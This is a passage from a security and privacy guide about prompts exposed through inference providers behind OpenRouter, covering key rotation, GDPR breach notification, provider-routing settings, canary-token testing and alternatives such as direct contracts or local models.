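| Together AI | MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 | Mainly 24 June and 4, 8 and 14 July |
| Phala | A DeepSeek model | 21 October to 8 November |
| MiniMax, Atlas Cloud, Novita or StreamLake | MiniMax models | Up to 22 October; the start date is unknown |

A request that doesn't match the table may still have been exposed, because some breached providers may not have disclosed their breaches. Secrets sent to any provider between July and November are worth checking.

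The activity log normally contains no text, so the team has to match the log's entries with its own records. If the team kept no prompts, it can read the code that builds them and list what the code inserts. The retailer's complaint tool, for instance, always adds the customer's message and may add the order history. Coding assistants need more attention because they read files by themselves and may have sent a configuration file that nobody meant to share.

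OpenRouter won't delete activity logs on request, which is a drawback for privacy but helps teams trace old requests. However, its *Data Processing Agreement*, last updated on 26 August 2026, promises to delete "Customer Data" within 30 business days of an emailed request. The two policies are compatible only if activity logs don't count as Customer Data, and the agreement doesn't specify whether they do. A deletion request still makes sense for a team that had turned on prompt logging, but it won't remove a copy that a thief already has.

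### Replacing exposed secrets

Access keys are the easiest secrets to find because many have a fixed format. Passwords have no fixed format, so a team has to search for the words around them, such as "password" or "login". Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude Sensitive Data in Prompts* is a ready-made search of this kind for prompts to Claude models on Amazon's cloud. It covers passwords, keys, card numbers and US social security numbers. A team using OpenRouter would have to adapt the search to its own logs.

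The team should replace any key it finds before investigating whether anyone stole it, because the investigation may take weeks and a thief could use the key sooner. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) described planting AWS keys in files on decoy web servers. Over six days, visitors using six rented machines took 53 of the keys and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of taking it. These keys came from web servers rather than prompts, but a thief who reads prompts could automate the same steps.

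A key that was sent in a prompt needs to be replaced, even if the prompt is deleted. Truffle Security's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of AI Training Data for Secrets* describes a working AWS key, linked to a Brazilian lending company, that someone had pasted into a chatbot along with some code. The conversation ended up in a public research dataset, and others copied it about 18 times, so by then only cancelling the key would have helped.

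Teams should first replace keys that can change or delete data, then those that can read customer records, then those that can only run up a bill. For each key, the team creates a new one, switches its software over and cancels the old one. It should then check the logs of the service the old key gave access to, going back to the first prompt that contained the key. An unfamiliar login in those logs is much better evidence of theft than anything in OpenRouter's records.

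Private links need similar treatment, and their owner can either require a login or create a new URL. The retailer can't replace its customers' names and addresses, so it has to consider whether to tell someone.

### When a customer has to notify others

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a subprocessor is another company that the processor brings in. When the retailer sends a complaint through OpenRouter, the retailer is the controller, OpenRouter is the processor and the inference provider is normally a subprocessor. If the provider forwards the complaint to MiniMax, MiniMax is another subprocessor.

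Article 28 of the GDPR governs this chain. The controller may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of protecting the data, and it needs a contract with them. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before it brings in another company, must impose the same data protection duties on that company, and remains liable to the controller if that company doesn't fulfil them. Forwarding prompts to an undisclosed reseller would probably break these rules. A company that uses the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use, so a marketplace seller who reads prompts out of curiosity would become one.

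OpenRouter follows this structure in its agreement. It promises a written contract with every subprocessor and accepts liability for their work as if it were its own, up to the limit in its terms of service. Customers can subscribe to 30 days' notice of new subprocessors, but the notice doesn't cover model providers. A new provider can therefore start receiving a customer's prompts without warning, unless the customer has restricted the choice of providers. Lawyers could disagree about whether this satisfies Article 28, which requires a processor with general authorisation to tell the controller about planned changes.

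Under the agreement, OpenRouter's zero data retention (ZDR) label reflects the provider's "published or represented policy", and OpenRouter does not guarantee that the provider complies. This term was in customers' contracts nearly three months before OpenRouter removed the label from 125 endpoints, though probably few customers had read it.

The legal guide *Personal Data Breach (Data Breach)* defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the loss, alteration or destruction of personal data, or to unauthorised access or disclosure. If an intruder copied the retailer's complaints, that would clearly qualify. A provider that stored prompts for longer than it had promised may have processed the data unlawfully, but if nobody else saw the prompts, there may have been no breach of security.

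Article 33 of the GDPR requires the controller to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. A later report has to give reasons for the delay. If the controller doesn't have all the facts in time, it can supply them in stages. It has to keep a record of the breach even if it decides not to notify the authority. GDPR.eu's *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority* reproduces the article's wording.

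The GDPR's 72-hour limit applies only to the controller. A processor has to tell the controller "without undue delay", with no fixed number of hours. OpenRouter's contract commits it to notifying customers within 72 hours of learning of a breach at OpenRouter or a subprocessor. These two periods can run one after the other, so the authority might hear about a breach six days after OpenRouter did. Any delay by the provider in telling OpenRouter would add to the total.

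The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 9/2022* generally treat a controller as aware of a breach once its processor has told it. A retailer that received OpenRouter's email on Saturday 21 November would then have had until Tuesday 24 November to notify its regulator. Counting from the email is safer, although the retailer could argue that it needed time to establish whether there had been a breach, because the email said only that third parties might have read the prompts.

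Under Article 34, the controller also has to tell the people whose data leaked, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A leaked complaint about a late parcel probably doesn't reach that level, but one containing a customer's bank details and home address could. The controller doesn't have to tell them if the thief couldn't read the data, for example because it was encrypted, but that exception rarely applies to stolen prompts because they were taken as readable text.

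If a software company builds the complaint tool for the retailer, the company is the retailer's processor and OpenRouter is a subprocessor. The company therefore has a duty to inform the retailer, which then decides whether to notify the authority and the customers.

The European Commission has proposed loosening these rules by extending the deadline to 96 hours and limiting notification to higher-risk breaches, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline* reports that on 20 August the proposal was still in committee and the 72-hour rule remained binding. The UK has its own version of the GDPR, and other countries have their own deadlines.

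### Restricting future requests

OpenRouter lets customers restrict each request with a group of settings called `provider`. The most useful for privacy are these:

- `zdr` set to true limits the request to endpoints with the ZDR label. On self-serve accounts, the team also has to choose "ZDR only" in its privacy settings to exclude Safety Retention endpoints.
- `data_collection` set to "deny" excludes providers that collect user data. The default, "allow", includes providers that store prompts and may train on them.
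- `only` lists the providers or endpoints that may receive the request, and `ignore` lists those that may not.
- `order` lists the providers to try first.
- `allow_fallbacks` controls whether OpenRouter may turn to a backup provider if the first one fails. The default is true.

The names `order` and `only` are easy to confuse. If a team lists two trusted providers under `order`, OpenRouter will prefer them but still use others if both are down. To prevent that, the team has to use `only` or turn off fallbacks. Using `only` is also safer than using `ignore`, because it automatically excludes providers that join OpenRouter later.

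The following request, in the programming language Python, restricts a complaint to a single endpoint:

```python
body = {
    "model": "google/gemma-4-31b-it",
    "input": complaint_text,
    "provider": {
        "only": ["deepinfra/fp8"],  # use this endpoint and no other
        "allow_fallbacks": False,   # if it fails, return an error
        "zdr": True,                # require the ZDR label
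        "data_collection": "deny",  # exclude data collectors
    },
}
```

The model and endpoint are examples from OpenRouter's documentation, not recommendations. The part after the slash matters because the data policy can differ between endpoints. Without it, "deepinfra" would match all of that provider's ordinary endpoints for the model, while "deepinfra/fp8" matches one version.

Per-request settings protect only the requests that include them, so the team should also turn on ZDR for the whole account. A request can add the restriction but can't remove it, so the account setting still applies if a developer leaves ZDR out of a request. Unlike the request setting, the account setting also stops OpenRouter's web search and page-fetching tools from using Firecrawl, one of the outside services that can run them, according to OpenRouter's ZDR documentation.

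*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that Dragos recommends checking that privacy settings change where requests go. A team can test this by sending a harmless prompt with `zdr` turned on to an endpoint without the ZDR label. The request should fail. If it succeeds, the setting isn't working as the team expected. The team can also save a dated copy of OpenRouter's list of eligible endpoints every day, so it can later check which endpoints the label covered when it sent a particular prompt.

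Neither check tests what the provider does with the prompt. An approved provider whose endpoint has the right label may still forward the prompt to somebody else, as Novita did with requests for MiniMax models. The team has to ask the provider whether it runs the model on its own machines, and get the answer in writing.

### Whether choosing providers reduces the risk

The developer Rašić (2026) argued in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security* that anyone who uses OpenRouter has to vouch for specific providers and send requests only to them. He called the ZDR setting "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", and he is right that the label can't force a provider to delete anything. But he also wrote that there had been no security breach, only providers that broke their promises, and the break-ins were security breaches. Together AI was a well-known company that many teams would have vouched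 for.

The benefit of choosing one provider depends on what the prompts contain. Suppose the retailer sends 1,000 prompts, all containing the same password, to a model with ten providers. One provider leaks everything it receives, but the retailer doesn't know which. If OpenRouter spreads the prompts over all ten, the leaking provider will almost certainly get the password. Picking one provider at random reduces that chance to 10%.

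If each prompt contains a different customer's address, spreading the prompts exposes about 100 addresses, and picking one provider gives a 10% chance of exposing all 1,000, so the average loss is the same. For data like this, choosing one provider helps only if the team can choose better than at random, for instance by reading contracts and incident reports. Sticking to one provider makes those checks practical, because few teams could examine ten companies properly.

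### What the restrictions cost

The most visible effect is failed requests. If no provider meets the data requirement, the request returns an error, according to OpenRouter's developer reference. A team that had limited its requests to one of the 125 endpoints could have seen its tool stop working in November. An error is the right outcome for sensitive data, but only if the tool handles it well. Some software reacts to an error by resending the request with fewer restrictions, which would send the prompt to the providers the team wanted to avoid. The tool should wait or tell the user instead.

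Two approved endpoints are much more reliable than one. If each is down 1% of the time and the outages are unrelated, one endpoint is unavailable for about seven hours a month, while both are unavailable at once for about four minutes. A team can list both under `only` and leave fallbacks on, so that OpenRouter can retry within the list. The calculation leaves out failures at OpenRouter itself. Its outages on 17 and 19 February 2026 affected customers whichever provider they had chosen, and OpenRouter traced both to its caching layer.

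Restrictions can also raise the price, because the endpoints they exclude may be the cheapest. The increase varies by model and may be small for a popular open model with many providers. A team that has set `max_price`, the most it will pay for a request, should check that at least one approved endpoint is within that limit, because otherwise the two settings together will block every request.

### Planting canary tokens

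A team can copy Dragos's method on a small scale by putting canary tokens in prompts to its own providers. It doesn't have to build the alarm itself. hrbrmstr used Tracebit Community, which sends an alert when someone tries a planted AWS key, and Canarytokens offers similar traps. A test could work like this:

1. Create a separate key for every prompt. Avoid links, which a security scanner may open.
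2. Put each key in an invented prompt that looks like ordinary work, such as a request to fix a configuration file. Invented prompts avoid the risk that the model copies a decoy key into an answer for a real customer.
3. Restrict each prompt to one endpoint, with fallbacks off. Otherwise a backup provider might receive the key.
4. Record the key, the time, the endpoint and the privacy settings.
5. Keep some keys that the team never sends to anyone, stored in the same place as the others. If someone uses one of those, the leak is in the team's own systems.

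Dragos advises treating any use of a planted key as an incident. The team should stop sending prompts to the endpoint that received the key, replace the real secrets it has sent there and tell OpenRouter, which can compare the report with others. The team can do all this before it knows whether the key leaked at the provider or at OpenRouter.

### How many tokens a test needs

The chance of at least one alarm is

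1 − (1 − f × u)^n

where f is the share of requests that someone copies, u is the chance that a thief uses a copied secret, and n is the number of tokens. The formula works by first calculating the chance of silence. A single token raises an alarm only if someone copies it and then uses it, which has probability f × u. It stays silent with probability 1 − f × u, and all n tokens stay silent with that probability multiplied by itself n times.

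Suppose an intruder copies 5% of requests and uses 20% of the secrets in them. Each token then has a 1% chance of raising an alarm. With 100 tokens, the chance of at least one alarm is about 63%, and with 300 it is about 95%. In general, a 95% chance takes about 3 ÷ (f × u) tokens, where f is the share of requests copied and u is the share of copied secrets used. If the intruder copies only 0.1% of requests, the team needs about 15,000 tokens. It also needs a full set for each endpoint it tests.

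The formula assumes that tokens are copied independently of one another, which is false if the theft happens in short windows. Suppose the intruder copies everything for 36 hours in a 30-day month and nothing the rest of the time. The average share is still 5%. But if the team sends all 300 tokens in one afternoon, either nearly all of them fall within the 36 hours or none do, and the chance of an alarm is about 5% instead of 95%. If it sends ten a day, evenly spaced, about 15 fall within the window and the chance is about 96%. Spreading the tokens out makes the test far better without requiring more of them, though it would probably still miss theft that lasted only an hour.

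The use of stolen secrets isn't independent either, because one thief usually decides what to do with all of them. A figure of 20% could mean that every thief tries a fifth of the keys, or that one thief in five tries all the keys and the other four only want the text. In the second case, the chance of an alarm can't exceed 20%, however many tokens the team sends.

Silence is therefore weak evidence that a provider is safe. Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that a provider is leaking. If the test would catch a leak 95% of the time, silence lowers that chance to about 0.6%. If only one thief in five would try the keys, silence lowers it to only about 8%. The team can't tell which case applies because it doesn't know who the thief would be.

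Tokens can also stay silent for technical reasons. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* that tokens that must send a signal back to their owner fail when the thief works offline or a service strips out the active content. They propose hiding identifiers in the wording and spacing of documents, which an AI service could check before its model reads them. This could help a company detect that someone has uploaded its files to a cooperating service. It wouldn't reveal an intruder inside a provider, because the intruder has no reason to run the check.

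### Direct contracts and other routers

A team that decides against OpenRouter's shared endpoints can sign a contract with a provider that runs the model itself. Its prompts then no longer pass through OpenRouter, and the team controls its own account settings, including ZDR. It can also ask for terms on forwarding and audits. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* reports that Dragos considers this the option with the least exposure, though a breach at the provider or one of its data-sharing agreements could still expose the prompts.

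A team that contracts directly with a provider can still be exposed to other companies the provider uses. In November 2025 an attacker broke into Mixpanel, an analytics company that OpenAI used for its developer website, and obtained limited information about OpenAI's API customers. According to BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users*, the attacker got no chat content or passwords. The breach was much milder than the thefts Dragos found, but the affected customers had no contract with Mixpanel either. The team also can't switch providers as easily, and has to build its own backup in case the provider fails.

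A team that switches to another router has to trust a different company, whose defaults may be worse for privacy. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, for example, logs prompts and responses unless the customer turns this off, whereas OpenRouter doesn't store them by default. Cloudflare's *Changelog* shows that since March 2026 customers have been able to log only the metadata. Since September they can also require requests to outside providers to use their own provider keys. Without that setting, a request could fall back to Cloudflare's account, where the customer's contract with the provider may not apply.

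Teams can also connect their own provider keys to OpenRouter, a reasonable compromise between a direct contract and the shared service. The provider then handles the prompt under the team's account, but OpenRouter can still read it. When a request lists providers in order, OpenRouter tries the team's key first, then its own shared capacity at that provider. A team that relies on its own contract should test what happens when its key fails.

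### Running a gateway or a model

A team can run the router itself, using software such as LiteLLM on its own servers. The prompts then don't pass through an outside router, and the team chooses which providers to use. The inference provider still receives the full text, so a self-run router wouldn't have prevented any of the thefts at providers.

It also gives the team a valuable system to defend, because an intruder in the gateway gets the keys to every provider and access to every prompt. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026), from Microsoft, describes attacks on AI systems exposed to the internet, including LiteLLM gateways. The attackers stole credentials, set up lasting access and mined cryptocurrency. The security newsletter tl;dr sec, summarising data from the internet-scanning company Censys, reports that the number of LiteLLM installations reachable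 from the internet rose 97% in nine months. Attackers were exploiting a flaw that let them get the provider keys without logging in.

These findings concern exposed gateways. A team can avoid much of the danger by making its gateway reachable only from its internal network and installing updates quickly. A company with security staff can do that, but a three-person team that installs LiteLLM once and forgets about it is probably worse off than with OpenRouter, which has staff who maintain the service.

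Only a model on the team's own hardware keeps prompts off other companies' servers. Ollama and llama.cpp are free and run open models locally, although Ollama also has a cloud mode that runs models on remote servers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list is NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $6,950. In *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, Dragos says that running models in-house makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

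Besides paying for the machine, a team has to maintain it and protect it from intruders, and a single machine has no backup. A desktop machine also can't run the largest models or serve many people at once. A smaller model may draft the retailer's replies to complaints well. But a team that needs the best available model for difficult programming can't run it on its own machine, because the companies that make the strongest models don't let customers download them.

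### Which data each option suits

Under OpenRouter's data processing agreement, customers agree not to send it "Sensitive Data" unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. The term covers health, financial and employment information as well as account passwords. Ordinary complaints can contain such data. A shopper who writes that a face cream caused a rash has given the retailer health information, and the retailer's tool may send it to OpenRouter without anyone noticing.

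Taiwan's Executive Yuan issued guidelines in 2023 that bar its staff from giving generative AI any confidential or personal information, but allow closed models on the government's own premises for some classified material. A private company doesn't have to be that strict, but it is sensible to decide what to share with AI based on the type of data.

| Data | Suitable option |
|---|---|
| Text that is already public, such as product descriptions | OpenRouter with its default settings |
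| Internal drafts without personal data or secrets | OpenRouter with ZDR and a short list of approved endpoints |
| Customers' names, addresses and orders | A direct contract, or a router used with the team's own provider keys |
| Health and financial information | A direct contract that expressly covers it, or the team's own hardware |
| Unreleased designs and other trade secrets whose loss would threaten the business | The team's own hardware |
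| Passwords and access keys | None of these; keep them out of prompts |

The table omits self-run gateways because they don't change what the provider sees. They suit companies that have security staff, already have contracts with several providers, and want one place to enforce their rules.

A team can also remove personal details from the data it sends. The retailer's tool could replace each customer's name and address with a code before sending the complaint, then put the real details back into the finished reply. The model can write an apology for a damaged sofa without the customer's address, and an intruder who copied the prompts would get far fewer addresses. Automatic replacement will miss some details, such as a name in the middle of a sentence, so the retailer should still treat the prompts as personal data.
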